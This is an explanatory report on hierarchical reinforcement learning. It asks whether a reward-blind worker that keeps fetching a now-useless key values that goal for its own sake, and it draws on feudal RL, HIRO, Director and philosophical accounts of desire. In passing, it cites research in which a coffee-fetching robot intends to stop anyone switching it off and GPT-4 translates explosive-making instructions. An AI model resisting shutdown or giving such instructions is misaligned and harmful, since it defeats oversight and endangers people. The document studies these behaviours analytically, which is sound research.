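# Does a reward-blind worker value its goal or only carry it out?

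## The question, and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial, error and numerical reward. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, the designers split the agent into levels, with a manager that sets goals and a worker that chooses the moves to reach them. *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1992) introduced the strict version, modelled on a feudal estate, in which each level earns reward for carrying out the order from above, whether or not the order was a good one. The worker at the bottom of such a chain is reward-blind, meaning that it never receives the reward for the real task.

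A reward-blind worker may keep pursuing a goal that has stopped being useful. It may have come to value the goal for its own sake, or it may only be carrying out a command that some part of it still stores. The two cases can look identical from the outside, and it is hard to say how they differ and what evidence would show the difference.

For example, a manager wants to get out of a building and assumes that the exit door is locked, so it sends a worker to fetch the key from the east room. Halfway there, the worker reaches a junction where it has a clear view of the door, which is already open. The worker continues to the key even though the key is now useless.

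The task reward is 10 for reaching the exit. The worker receives only the goal reward, which is 1 for reaching the key. Each step subtracts 0.1 from both rewards. Suppose the exit is five steps from the junction, through the door, and the key is four steps east, down a dead end. Leaving at once gives a task reward of 10 − 0.5 = 9.5. Fetching the key, walking back and then leaving takes 13 steps and gives 8.7, which is 0.8 less. In goal reward, walking to the key gives 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, while leaving through the door gives −0.5. The worker was trained only on goal reward, and by that measure going on to the key is correct.

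### Reward, return and value

The basic vocabulary is standard, and Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives it in its current form. A state is the situation at a given moment: where the worker stands, whether it holds the key, whether the door is open. An action is one move, such as a step east. A policy, written π, is the rule that picks an action in each state, or gives each action a probability. The return is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

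G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Murphy's illustration uses γ = 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. The sums in the key example used γ = 1, which means no discount. At γ = 0.99 the direct route is worth about 9.12 and the detour about 7.64, so discounting nearly doubles the difference between the two routes.

The value function V(s) is the return an agent can expect from state s if it follows a given policy. Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows the policy after that.

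Reward and value differ in the case of the key. Picking it up gives no task reward, but standing in the east room with the key, nine steps from the exit, has a value of 10 − 0.9 = 9.1 because the exit comes next. If the door is locked, standing in the same spot without the key has a far lower value, since there is no way out. If the door is open, the value is 9.1 with or without the key.

An instrumental goal is a means to something else, and a terminal goal is an end in itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) illustrates the difference with a woman who picks vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and care about her health, and an assistant that watches only her choice cannot tell which. The paper then uses a model with three states to show how much damage confusing the two kinds of goal can do. The common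 state gives no reward, the instrumental state gives −1 per visit, and the terminal state gives a large reward M but sends the agent back to the common state for a very long time. Suppose a designer assigns a reward of M/20 to the instrumental state because good things often follow from it. For large M and a long enough wait, the best policy under this faulty reward is to stay in the instrumental state forever. Under the true reward, that policy earns −1 per step, the worst result the model allows.

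A manager that rewards its worker for reaching a key does something similar on purpose, since it turns the value of the key into a reward. The harm is smaller in the key example because the reward comes only once, on arrival, so the worker gains nothing by loitering. The result also doesn't settle the question about workers, because the agent that Marklund and colleagues describe does exactly what its reward function favours, and the error is in the reward. Whether an agent trained on such a reward also comes to pursue the means as its own end is a separate question about the agent. This report uses "terminalization" for the process in which a goal starts as a means and comes to be pursued for its own sake.

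### A goal as an input

An ordinary policy π(a | s) serves a single goal. A goal-conditioned policy, π(a | s, g), also takes the current goal g as input, so one network can serve many goals. In *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017), each goal has its own reward function. The value Q(s, a, g) is the return, measured by the reward function for g, from taking action a in state s and then following the policy with g as its goal.

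At the junction, with g = key and the best possible play afterwards, stepping east has a Q of 0.6. Stepping through the door first has a Q of 0.4, since the worker must turn round and the trip takes six steps. If the goal changes to the exit, and the manager gives a reward of 1 for reaching that instead, stepping through the door has a Q of 0.5 and stepping east has a Q of 0.3. The ranking of the two moves has flipped, although the worker's position and weights (the numbers inside the network that training adjusts) are the same. When the goal is the key, opening or shutting the door does not change the Q of 0.6 for stepping east, because no part of the worker's goal reward depends on the door, even if the worker can see it.

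Kulkarni, Narasimhan and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a manager and a worker on the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, which gives 100 points for a key and another 300 for opening a door with it. A deep Q-network, the usual single-level method of the time, scored 0, while the two-level agent learned to collect about 400 points per episode. Its worker received the last four frames of the game and, as its goal input, a mask, which is an extra image layer that marks where on the screen the current goal lies.

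### Two ways for a goal to go stale

A stale goal is one that the worker still pursues even though it no longer serves the task or the manager has replaced it. "Pursues" means only that the worker's actions lead to the goal. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, defines a goal by a vector that the policy can take as input, a reward function, and a continuation function that determines how long the goal stays in force. The errand in the example ends when the worker reaches the key, and no part of it refers to the door.

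A goal can become outdated because the manager has not updated it. The manager may not have detected that the door is open, or it may have no way to intervene. The agent that Kulkarni and colleagues built keeps each goal until the worker reaches it or the episode ends, and they list the ability to interrupt a goal in progress as a missing feature. Murphy notes that other feudal workers run for a fixed number of steps. In Dayan and Hinton's maze, a manager regained control only when the agent crossed into a new region on that manager's coarser map, and the system needed a time-out for cases where a lower level was stuck with a command it could not carry out. This rigidity can be worth accepting because, as Klissarov and colleagues point out, running one skill for many steps spreads the work of choosing it over those steps, though performance may suffer if conditions change partway through.

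In all these designs, the worker that keeps walking to the useless key is following its current instructions. Its persistence is evidence about the manager, or about how often the manager can update those instructions, and about very little else.

In a different case, the manager sees the open door and switches the goal from the key to the exit, but the worker still walks east. Something on the worker's side of the hierarchy now keeps directing it toward the key. Here it starts to be plausible that the worker values the key, though more mundane explanations remain. The worker takes the same path in both cases, four steps east from the junction, so to tell them apart an observer needs a record of what the manager sent and when.

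### The trouble with "intrinsic"

Much of the relevant literature uses the word "intrinsic", but in different senses. In psychology, people have an intrinsic motivation when they do something for the satisfaction of doing it and not for a separate reward, a definition that *Intrinsic Motivation in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) quotes. Machine learning borrowed the term and changed its meaning. In reinforcement learning, an "intrinsic reward" is usually one that the agent itself computes, while the "extrinsic" reward comes from the environment and tracks the task. Many agents learn from a weighted sum of both, as *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes; for a reward-blind worker, the weight on the task reward is zero. The goal reward for the key is intrinsic in this sense, because a module inside the agent checks whether the worker has arrived and gives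 the reward of 1.

Alignment writing kept the older sense of "intrinsic". *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) calls a goal intrinsic if we want it for its own sake, and calls the change from an instrumental goal to an intrinsic one "intrinsification" (terminalization). A reader who applies that sense to the reinforcement learning papers will conclude, only because the word has two senses, that every worker with an intrinsic reward already has a terminal goal.

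We can resolve this by keeping two distinctions separate, as *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2019) does, crediting Oudeyer and Kaplan. Whether motivation is intrinsic or extrinsic depends on why the agent acts, while whether a reward is internal or external depends on where it comes from. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) gives the example of hunger, which arises inside the body even though the search for food is extrinsically motivated. Likewise, the agent computes the reward for the key internally, but the manager offers it in order to reach the exit.

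*Intrinsic motivations and open-ended learning* (2019) calls the term "intrinsic" misleading, because it suggests "internal", but keeps it out of tradition. The meanings of the term get mixed up in practice. Kulkarni and colleagues write in their abstract of agents that explore new behaviour "for its own sake", but their manager learns to choose the key because the key leads to points. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning Problems for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (2023) uses the term in a third way, for goals the agent generates itself. By that definition, the goal of reaching the key is intrinsic to the agent as a whole but external to the worker. The terms "goal reward", for the reward for reaching a goal, and "terminal goal", for something pursued for its own sake, avoid this confusion.

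### Four explanations for the trip to the key

Why, then, does the worker go on? There are four candidates.

- The old goal is still in the input. The manager never changed it, or the change has not yet come through the channel.
- A copy sits in memory. Some policies carry information forward from step to step; in a recurrent network, for instance, a hidden state summarises what the agent has observed so far. "Key" can survive there after the input has changed to "exit".
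- Training has fixed the goal in the weights. If nearly every errand in training led to a key, the network may head for keys whatever the input is. Klissarov and colleagues mention the extreme version, a single network with no explicit goals at all, only goals implicit in its parameters.
- The worker values the key. It pursues the key as an end, and the open door gives it no reason to stop.

The entry about weights needs care, because every competent worker stores in its weights *how* to reach the key. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) observes that even a collection of separate policies, one per goal, formally counts as one goal-conditioned policy whose input selects which one to run. It would be unusual for the weights to make that selection too, so that the worker goes to the key when the input specifies the exit.

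The list also mixes two kinds of answer. Input, memory and weights are places where a goal can be held, while valuing concerns how the worker uses a goal, wherever it is held. A valued goal has to be held somewhere, so the explanations can combine. For example, a worker might value the key and store that goal only in its memory. Wiping the memory would then send it to the exit, just as it would send a worker that had merely failed to clear an old order. Finding the stored copy therefore neither supports nor refutes the claim that the worker valued the key. A goal can also be held in more than one place. A faint trace of "key" in memory and weights that already favour keys may together get the worker past the open door when neither would alone.

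## How a worker is trained without the task reward

An agent in a large maze may wander for thousands of steps before it first finds the goal, and it learns nothing from the task reward until then. Dayan and Hinton designed their 1992 system so that the lower parts of the agent could learn something useful in the meantime. A manager rewards its sub-manager for smaller achievements, such as getting into the next region of the maze, so the sub-manager can become good at moving around even if the agent has never reached the goal.

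The system is a chain of command with several levels, and only the bottom level moves the agent. Dayan and Hinton use the term *reward hiding* for the rule that each level earns reward only for carrying out its orders. A sub-manager that fails to carry out its orders gets no reward, even if it happens to achieve its manager's own goal.

Reward hiding also determines whether the manager or the worker needs correcting after a bad result. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style overview, notes that the manager may have chosen a poor goal or the worker may have failed to carry out a good one. If the worker reached the goal and the result was still bad, only the manager needs correcting.

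Under *information hiding*, a sub-manager is not told what task its manager is working on, and a super-manager is not told how its manager carried out an order. Each manager receives only as much detail about the world as its own orders require, along with whether an order succeeded and what penalty it incurred. Dayan and Hinton recognized that a sub-manager that knew the larger task could sometimes do better by going around its manager, as the worker at the open door could. But if every sub-manager knew the whole task, each would face a problem as large as the original one, and the hierarchy would gain nothing.

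### The maze

Dayan and Hinton tested the system on a grid maze. They divided the grid into quarters, each quarter into quarters again, and so on down to single squares, and gave each region its own manager. A manager can send the agent north, south, east or west into a neighbouring region, or order a search for the goal inside the current region. The top manager, whose region is the whole maze, can only order a search. The bottom level can only make compass moves, because there is nothing smaller than a square to search.

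Each manager keeps a Q-value for every order it could give, which depends on the agent's location and the order the manager itself has received. For example, if a manager has been ordered to get the agent into the region to the south, its Q-values estimate the length of the path to the squares just across the southern border, depending on which way the agent sets off. The order the manager chooses becomes part of the state for the level below, which is an early form of the goal input.

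After a move, a manager updates its Q-values only if the move changed the agent's position on that manager's map and the levels below did what their orders required. Without this condition, a manager that ordered "east" could credit that order for a success that happened because the agent drifted north. The condition also makes learning start at the bottom, since a manager cannot learn until its subordinates can follow orders. The top levels learn later, but their task is easier because they have few regions to tell apart.

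On a maze of 32 by 32 squares, the feudal system was at first slower than standard single-level Q-learning. It wasted many moves while learning not to attempt impossible orders or search in the wrong regions. After that it learned much faster, because a manager could send the agent straight to the part of the maze where it expected the goal. Dayan and Hinton made little effort to tune the learning parameters, so the size of the difference is less informative than which system learned faster. Their tests on other mazes suggested that the feudal system's advantage appears sooner on more complex tasks.

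### Searching in the old place

Dayan and Hinton then moved the goal. The feudal system again started slowly and finished ahead. It was slow to learn to stop searching the original place, but then it explored efficiently because its low-level Q-values still encoded how to get around.

The paper does not name the level that held the outdated expectation, but we can work it out from the list of orders. The Q-values for an order such as "get into the region to the south" depend on the walls, which had not moved. Only the values used during a search became false. Most of these belonged to managers, which used them to choose which quarter to send the agent to and where to order a closer look. The bottom level held the few others, because it had learned which square contained the goal when it was ordered to search a block of four. But that memory could only matter after the managers above had sent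 the agent to the old block.

This agent kept returning to an empty place because the managers' estimates of where to find the reward were out of date, and the level that moved the agent mostly carried out their commands.

The 1992 paper also explains what an order means to the sub-manager that receives it. The order starts as an arbitrary symbol. During training, the sub-manager learns which choices earn reward when the symbol is present, and the order comes to mean its influence on those choices. For the worker in the building, "key" means a tendency to step east at the junction, along with similar tendencies everywhere else, rather than "the thing that opens the door". A worker can therefore understand an order perfectly, in this sense, without any information about what it is for. An order that doesn't affect the worker's choices means nothing to it, whatever the manager intended.

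### FeUdal Networks and the partly blind worker

Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the idea with deep networks. Their manager and worker are both recurrent, and they share a module that processes the image on the screen. A goal is a direction in the manager's learned representation of the state, which is a list of numbers that summarises the situation. The manager looks c steps ahead, with c = 10 in the experiments, and learns by this rule:

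change in g(t) ∝ A(t) × ∇ cos( s(t+c) − s(t), g(t) )

Here s(t) is the manager's representation of the state at time t and g(t) is the goal. The cosine is 1 if two directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. A(t) is the return that the agent got minus the return that the manager expected. The rule turns the goal towards the direction in which the state moved over those ten steps if A(t) is positive, and away from it if A(t) is negative. Unlike Dayan and Hinton's managers, this manager can learn from a disobeyed order, because the rule uses the direction that the agent took.

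The worker's goal reward also uses the cosine:

Rᴵ(t) = average over i = 1 … c of cos( s(t) − s(t−i), g(t−i) )

The reward formula covers the last ten steps. For each step, it measures how well the agent's movement since then matches the goal the manager set at that step. One step after the manager switches to a new goal, nine of the ten terms still refer to goals from before the switch, so for a short time the worker earns reward for following goals that the manager has already replaced. The worker's input pools recent goals in a similar way.

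This worker is only partly reward-blind. Vezhnevets and colleagues, who call their approach softer than Dayan and Hinton's, train the worker on R + αRᴵ, where R is the return in task reward and Rᴵ is the goal reward. They drew α at random between 0 and 1, so the goal reward never had a larger weight than the task reward. The goal reward could still dominate in practice, because it arrives at every step while many games rarely give points.

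On *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent solved the first room in under 200 million training steps and later scored up to 2,600 points. A single-level recurrent network needed more than 300 million steps to solve the first room and then stayed at 400 points until about 900 million. Two of the manager's learned goals, the ladder and the key, matched places that Kulkarni and colleagues had marked by hand.

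The experiments that changed one part of the design at a time give more direct evidence about blindness. In one, Vezhnevets and colleagues trained the worker on goal reward alone. It did worse than the full agent but better than the other variants in that comparison. In another, they removed the goal reward and trained the manager's output with gradients from the worker, so that the whole system learned as one network. That did clearly worse. They had predicted that such training would strip the goals of their meaning and make them ordinary internal variables. The drop in score fits the prediction but does not prove it, since the change also removed a source of reward.

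The goal reward was therefore useful, and adding some task reward also helped. Higher values of α went with higher scores on *Gravitar* and *Amidar*, but on other games the best value could be below 1.

### HIRO and Director

A year later, Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, trained a deep worker that received no task reward at all. Their system, HIRO, controls a simulated four-legged robot called an ant. Every c steps the manager picks a goal g, which is a desired change in the positions of the robot's body and limbs. The worker's reward is minus the distance that remains after each move:

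r = −‖ s(t) + g(t) − s(t+1) ‖

Between the manager's decisions, a fixed formula adjusts g so that the target stays in the same place as the robot moves. In the key example, with the junction at (0, 0) and the key at (4, 0), four steps east from the junction earn −3, −2, −1 and 0. A step north from the junction earns about −4.1. The reward depends only on positions. The HIRO worker also observes other things, including the location of the final target in the navigation tasks, but it earns nothing for getting there unless the manager's goal is in the same place.

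HIRO reached the end of a maze in 99% of trials. It succeeded in 92% when the ant had to push a block out of the way, and in 66% when it had to push a block into a chasm and walk across. A single-level policy made almost no progress. Nachum and colleagues also rebuilt the main components of FeUdal Networks, and their version never succeeded on any of the three tasks. However, they did not have the original code, and the tasks suited HIRO's use of raw positions as goals, so this result is better evidence about how to describe goals than about how much of the task reward a worker should see.

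HIRO learns from stored experience, and the manager's old records become misleading as the worker improves. Suppose an early worker was given the goal "four steps east" and ended up two steps north. The current worker would go east, so the record no longer shows what that goal leads to. HIRO therefore replaces the goal in the record. It considers ten candidates (the original goal, the change that actually occurred, and eight random variations on that change) and keeps the one under which the current worker would be most likely to take the old actions. This relabelling updates the manager's training data to match the current worker, but gives the worker no information about what the goals are for. An investigator who wants to know which goals the manager actually set must keep the original goals separate from the relabelled ones.

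Nachum and colleagues tried relabelling the worker's data as well, with random goals. Learning sped up at first and then levelled off. They suspect that relabelling required the worker to learn to satisfy almost any goal, including many the manager would never set.

*Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lee and colleagues, 2022) introduces Director, an agent that observes only images. Director first learns a world model, a network that predicts how the situation will develop. Every 8 steps, the manager sets a new goal, which is a full description of a desired state in 1,024 numbers. The worker's reward measures how closely the current state matches that description in both direction and size. Both levels train on trajectories that the world model generates with their current policies, so Director has no old data to relabel.

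In the standard version of Director, the worker maximises goal reward and receives no task reward. The manager maximises task reward plus a smaller exploration bonus. Hafner and colleagues also tested a variant in which the worker received both goal reward, weighted at 1.0, and task reward, weighted at 0.5. That variant closed the remaining gap to DreamerV2, a strong single-level agent, on standard benchmarks. The standard version still solved a wide range of those tasks, and it learned all four ant mazes in the study, while DreamerV2 learned only the smallest.

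Task reward can affect even the blind worker in one indirect way. The world model learns to predict task reward and also provides the worker's input, so that input may carry information about where reward lies, although the worker's own training gives it no reason to use that information.

Director also trains its worker as if goals never changed. Each practice stretch has a single goal, and the estimate of what comes after it assumes the goal stays the same. This lets the worker learn to reach distant goals, but the worker never practises dropping one.

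A worker trained without the task reward can still pursue goals that serve the task. In *Pong*, Director's manager set an image with a higher score on the display as the goal, and the worker earned its goal reward by beating the opponent.

### The trip to the key as two learning problems

In the key example, one walk through the building produces training data for two separate problems.

The manager's actions are goals, and its reward is the task reward. Sending the worker to the key is worth 8.7 whether the door is open or locked, since the worker comes back with the key. Sending it straight to the exit is worth 9.5 if the door is open, but if the door is locked, the worker loses 0.1 per step and never reaches the exit. The best goal therefore depends on the door, and the manager can learn this as long as it can see the door when it chooses.

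In the worker's problem, the actions are single steps. With Q-learning, the worker updates its estimates like this:

Q(s, a, g) ← Q(s, a, g) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′, g) − Q(s, a, g) ]

Here r is the goal reward, s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the next action a′, and η sets the size of the update. With g = key and no discount, the last step to the key is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The three steps before it are worth 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, counting back to the junction. Training produces the same four values whether the door is open or locked.

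| Choice at the junction | Door locked | Door open |
|---|---|---|
| Manager sends the worker to the key | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| Manager sends the worker to the exit | −0.1 per step, no exit | 9.5 |
| Worker with goal "key" steps east | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Worker with goal "key" tries the door | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The door does affect the bottom row, because a worker that bumps into a locked door loses one step, while a worker that walks through an open one must also walk back. So the open door's only effect on the worker's training is to make leaving look slightly worse. The 0.8 that the agent loses by fetching the key appears only in the manager's problem.

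The same reasoning applies to any goal. Suppose a fact about the world changes neither the goal reward nor the best route to the goal. Then it does not change the value of taking that route, so training on the goal reward cannot make the worker learn to give up because of that fact.

More training does not stop the worker from walking past the open door when its goal is "key". AIhub's *Theoretical remarks on feudal hierarchies and reinforcement learning* (2024) explains a proof by Carvalho, Melo and Santos that Q-learning converges to the correct solution at every level of a feudal hierarchy, even though each level learns while the others are still changing. For the goal "key", the correct solution is to walk east past the door. When the manager learns to send "exit" instead, the worker receives a different input, and its estimates for "key" stay the same.

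A well-trained manager, however, will rarely order the worker to go to the key when the door is visibly open, so the worker will have little practice with that combination. If the worker is a neural network, its behaviour there depends on how it generalises from other situations, and it might or might not go to the key. The goal reward still never penalises it for going.

Director's goals add another complication because they describe a whole state. If the manager's goal shows the key in hand and the door shut, an open door slightly lowers the match. That could give the worker a reason to shut the door, but not to leave.

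A partly blind worker, by contrast, is trained on both the task reward and the goal reward. FeUdal Networks adds them in a weighted sum, with α as the weight on the goal reward. Counting only the goal reward for this errand, fetching the key and then leaving is worth 8.7 + 0.6α, while leaving at once is worth 9.5 − 0.5α. Leaving at once is better whenever α is below about 0.73. The worker has a reason to abandon the key at α = 0.5 but not at α = 0.9, although it receives the full task reward in both cases.

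### Hierarchical methods in 2025 and 2026

FeUdal Networks now serves mainly as a point of comparison, for example in *HERAKLES* (2025), a study of agents built on language models. HIRO's scheme is still used in *S3* (2026), where a manager sets a goal every c steps, the worker earns more reward the closer it gets to that goal, and the environment rewards only the manager. Other designs give the worker a share of the task reward. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air-Ground Delivery in Urban System* (2026), the worker earns a reward for using a drone when the manager favours drones, plus a reward that all parts of the system share.

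*Hierarchical Message-Passing Policies for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) departs from reward hiding more thoroughly. Its worker's reward is the advantage function of the level above, which measures how much better a choice is than that level's average. If the door is open and the manager would otherwise send the worker to the exit, ordering the key has an advantage of 8.7 − 9.5 = −0.8, so a worker trained this way would receive a signal that fetching the key had become a worse choice.

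The field's sources of data have also changed. Klissarov and colleagues sort current methods by whether they learn from fresh experience, from stored datasets or with the help of foundation models, which are large networks trained in advance on broad data. HIQL is a common design for learning from stored datasets, and *Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from it. The high level predicts a state k steps ahead on the way to the final goal, and the low level receives only that nearby state as its goal. This division is attractive because it simplifies learning. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) argues that the right action for a distant goal can depend on the layout of the entire environment, while each half of a divided policy has less to learn.

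Choi, Lee and Seo (2026), in *Chain-of-Goals Hierarchical Policy for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, object that such low levels "blindly" pursue mistaken goals, and that separate training objectives keep corrections from reaching them. They put both levels into one network, which sees the final goal throughout as it produces a series of intermediate goals and then an action. Their agent beat strong baselines on navigation and manipulation tasks. But the training rule for the action still weights each example by its progress towards the nearest intermediate goal. The part that acts can now see the final goal, much as the worker can see the open door, but that alone does not make the nearest goal count for less when it stops being useful.

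In robotics, the commands are now often sentences. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes Hi Robot, in which a model that handles images and text breaks a task into steps and passes them to a separate low-level policy. Another system, π0.5, uses one model for both jobs. It first predicts a subtask, such as "pick up the plate", and then the movements. *τ0-VLA* (2026) divides the work as in feudal reinforcement learning, with the high level choosing the appropriate subtask and the low level determining how to carry it out.

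Many of these low levels learn without any reward. *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (2026) trains its controller to imitate expert demonstrations, given a command. In *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* (2026), the low level learns from the correct commands in a dataset and gets the high level's commands only at run time. It also receives the overall instruction, so this design keeps reward hiding but not information hiding.

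The argument from the key example does not apply directly to imitation, because what the worker learns depends on what the demonstrators did. If people told to "fetch the key" turned back when they saw an open door, a worker could learn to do the same. What it learns also depends on how the demonstrations are labelled. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) trains its low level by imitation with learned goal labels, and uses reinforcement learning only to choose goals. If a labelling method marks the walk back to the door as "go to the exit", the dataset contains two successful errands and no example of someone abandoning one.

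Teams of language-model agents have a similar division of labour. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, describes an orchestrator that creates sub-agents and gives them tasks. Only the orchestrator is trained, while the sub-agents are frozen, so success or failure at the overall task doesn't change them. Freezing them also avoids the question of which agent to credit for a result. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, calls this the clearest public example of trained orchestration. None of the 84 works in Zhang's collection, which runs to May 4, 2026, explicitly trains the decision about when to stop with reinforcement learning.

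## What it would mean for a worker to value its goal

A reward-blind worker goes to the key when the manager orders it to. Whether it also values the key depends on what valuing is, and philosophers and AI researchers disagree about that. What an agent values could be whatever drives its learning, whatever plays a certain role in its choices, whatever best predicts its behaviour, or whatever it would protect from change. A worker that walks to the key may value it under some of these definitions but not others.

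### Ends as what drives learning

The philosopher Timothy Schroeder proposed in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) that to want something for its own sake is to treat it as a reward. On his account, this means that representing the thing as present helps produce the signal the agent learns from. Schroeder located this signal in the brain's dopamine system. He and Nomy Arpaly developed the theory further in *In Praise of Desire* (2014).

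The theory is easy to apply to reinforcement learning. Fetching the key earns the worker its goal reward, which changes its weights, so under the theory the key is an end for the worker as long as the order is "key". The worker's end changes with each new order, so when the manager switches the order to "exit", the exit becomes its end instead.

If so, every reward-blind worker in training has terminal goals, which would settle the question. But the theory's implications for stale goals seem backwards. Suppose the manager never notices the open door. The goal reward is still for the key, so a worker that fetches the key is pursuing its own end. Now suppose the manager changes the order to "exit" and the worker still walks east toward the key. The goal reward is now for the exit, so Schroeder's theory implies that this worker wants the exit and not the key, even though it is the only one of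 the two that behaves as if it were attached to the key.

A defender of the theory can answer that the disobedient worker is acting from habit, like someone who drives to their old office by mistake, and that a habit is not a desire. That is fair, but the theory also has trouble with workers that have finished training. Designers often freeze a network's weights before they put it to use. A frozen worker walks to the key exactly as before, but it no longer learns, so nothing drives its learning. On this theory, either the worker has stopped wanting anything, or a dormant capacity to learn from the key is enough to count as wanting the key.

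### Ends as what guides choices

On a functional account, a goal is terminal if the agent looks for new means to it when the old ones fail, and does not pursue it for the sake of a further goal. If the east corridor to the key is blocked, an agent whose goal is the key looks for another route, while an agent with only a habit of stepping east still tries to step east.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) precisely defines intention, a closely related notion. In the definition's simplest form, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good once it too was certain to produce that outcome. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. Bob intends to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if the money were certain to arrive anyway. He does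 not intend to destroy the car, because he would still start the fire if the car were certain to be lost anyway.

The worker at the junction can earn 0.6 by walking to the key. If it were certain to have the key in four steps whatever it did, any other four steps would also earn 0.6. The worker therefore intends to get the key. A manager that believes the door is locked also intends this, because with the key guaranteed it could send the worker straight out and earn 9.5 instead of 8.7. This holds even if the door is open, since intention depends on what the agent believes.

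Ward and colleagues deliberately count both means and ends as intended, so a robot that fetches coffee also intends to get the beans and to stop anyone from switching it off. We can separate means from ends by holding fixed the outcome that the means would serve. Suppose the agent is certain to get out of the building whatever it does. The manager then has no reason to send anyone for the key, but the worker still earns 0.6 by fetching it. The key is therefore a means of getting out for the manager, while the worker's pursuit of it does not depend on getting out.

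An agent can also intend something only because it was instructed to. Ward and colleagues told GPT-4, a language model from 2023, to make a user say "banana". When the user asked about breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user's message already contained "banana", but kept hinting when the message contained "apple" instead. Their behavioural test for intention checks whether an agent changes course once an outcome is certain. By that test, GPT-4 intended to make the user say "banana".

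That test can mislead, because the change that guarantees the outcome may also change other things. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added words may have made it recognise what the text was, or shifted its balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. Similarly, giving the worker a key could lead the manager to send a new order, so an observer would have to keep the order the same.

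The worker's pursuit of the key does depend on the order, since changing the order to "exit" reverses how it ranks its two moves. We can describe such a worker as having one lasting goal, to reach whatever the order names, or as having many goals that the order switches on and off. Both descriptions fit ordinary training, because the rewards are the same. They differ if the worker can influence its orders. A worker with the one lasting goal would benefit from an easy order, ideally one that names the square it is standing on, whereas a worker that wants the key while the order is "key" would benefit from keeping that order in force.

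Every reward-blind worker pursues its goal independently of the task, so independence from the order is better evidence that a worker values its goal. In the functional sense, a worker values the key if it finds new routes to the key when the old ones close, and keeps doing so after a new order has taken effect. A worker that mistakes a stored copy of "key" for its current order does not value the key in this sense, because it is still trying to obey.

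### Ends as what predicts behaviour

Daniel Dennett argued in *The Intentional Stance* (1987) that a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent that has them. On this view, a system can have a goal that isn't written down anywhere inside it. In an earlier book, Dennett described a chess program that, according to a critic, thought it should get its queen out early, although no part of the program contained that rule.

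An observer who sees only the worker's path can predict its four steps east perfectly by assuming that it wants the key. An observer who also sees the orders does better by assuming that it does what the manager orders, since this also predicts what it does on other errands. If the worker still goes east after the order changes to "exit", the assumption that it wants the key again predicts better. The observer's conclusion therefore depends on how many situations they consider and whether they can see the orders.

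Dennett also described a design stance, in which we predict what a system will do from how it is built. From "the old order is still in its memory" we can predict that clearing the memory will send the worker to the exit, which we could not predict from "it wants the key". If clearing the memory does send the worker to the exit, the design stance has let us predict more, and saying that the worker wants the key adds little. Ward and colleagues are similarly cautious about their behavioural test, which can be used to attribute intentions to almost any system that adapts. They consider the test more appropriate the better the system fits the model of a rational agent.

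### Why the key was never a means for the worker

In the usual account of terminalization, a single agent comes to value a means as an end. A person might want money for what it buys and end up wanting the money itself. A reward-blind worker doesn't fit this account, because it never went for the key in order to get out. It gets no reward for leaving the building, and the order "key" doesn't include the reason for the errand. The key was a means for the manager, which is a different part of the agent, so it can't turn from a means into an end for the worker.

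The argument is weaker for a partly blind worker, such as the one in FeUdal Networks. While the door is locked, such a worker fetches the key both to get out and to earn goal reward for reaching it. If the door opens and the weight on goal reward is 0.9, it still fetches the key, even though it would get out either way. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent does not intend an outcome that happens whatever it does, so getting out is no longer one of the worker's reasons for fetching the key. But the worker itself has not changed, since the key was already an end for it as well as a means while the door was locked.

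Even a fully reward-blind worker does some things only as a means to an end. It walks down the east corridor to get the key, and it could in principle come to value being in the corridor for its own sake. That would be terminalization in the ordinary sense, but the worker would be terminalizing its own route rather than the manager's goal.

Obeying the order "key" consists in reaching the key, so reaching it is not a means to obeying the order. Arpaly and Schroeder similarly distinguish wanting something as a means from wanting it as a realisation of what one wants. A worker could still change in a way that resembles terminalization, if it first went to the key only when the order named it and later went there regardless. Its going to the key would then no longer depend on an order, though it never depended on the exit.

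### Treating the whole agent as the subject

One reply is that we should ask about the whole agent, which includes both manager and worker, rather than the worker alone. The agent fetches the key to get out. If it keeps fetching keys when the door is open, a means has become an end for the agent, whichever part is responsible.

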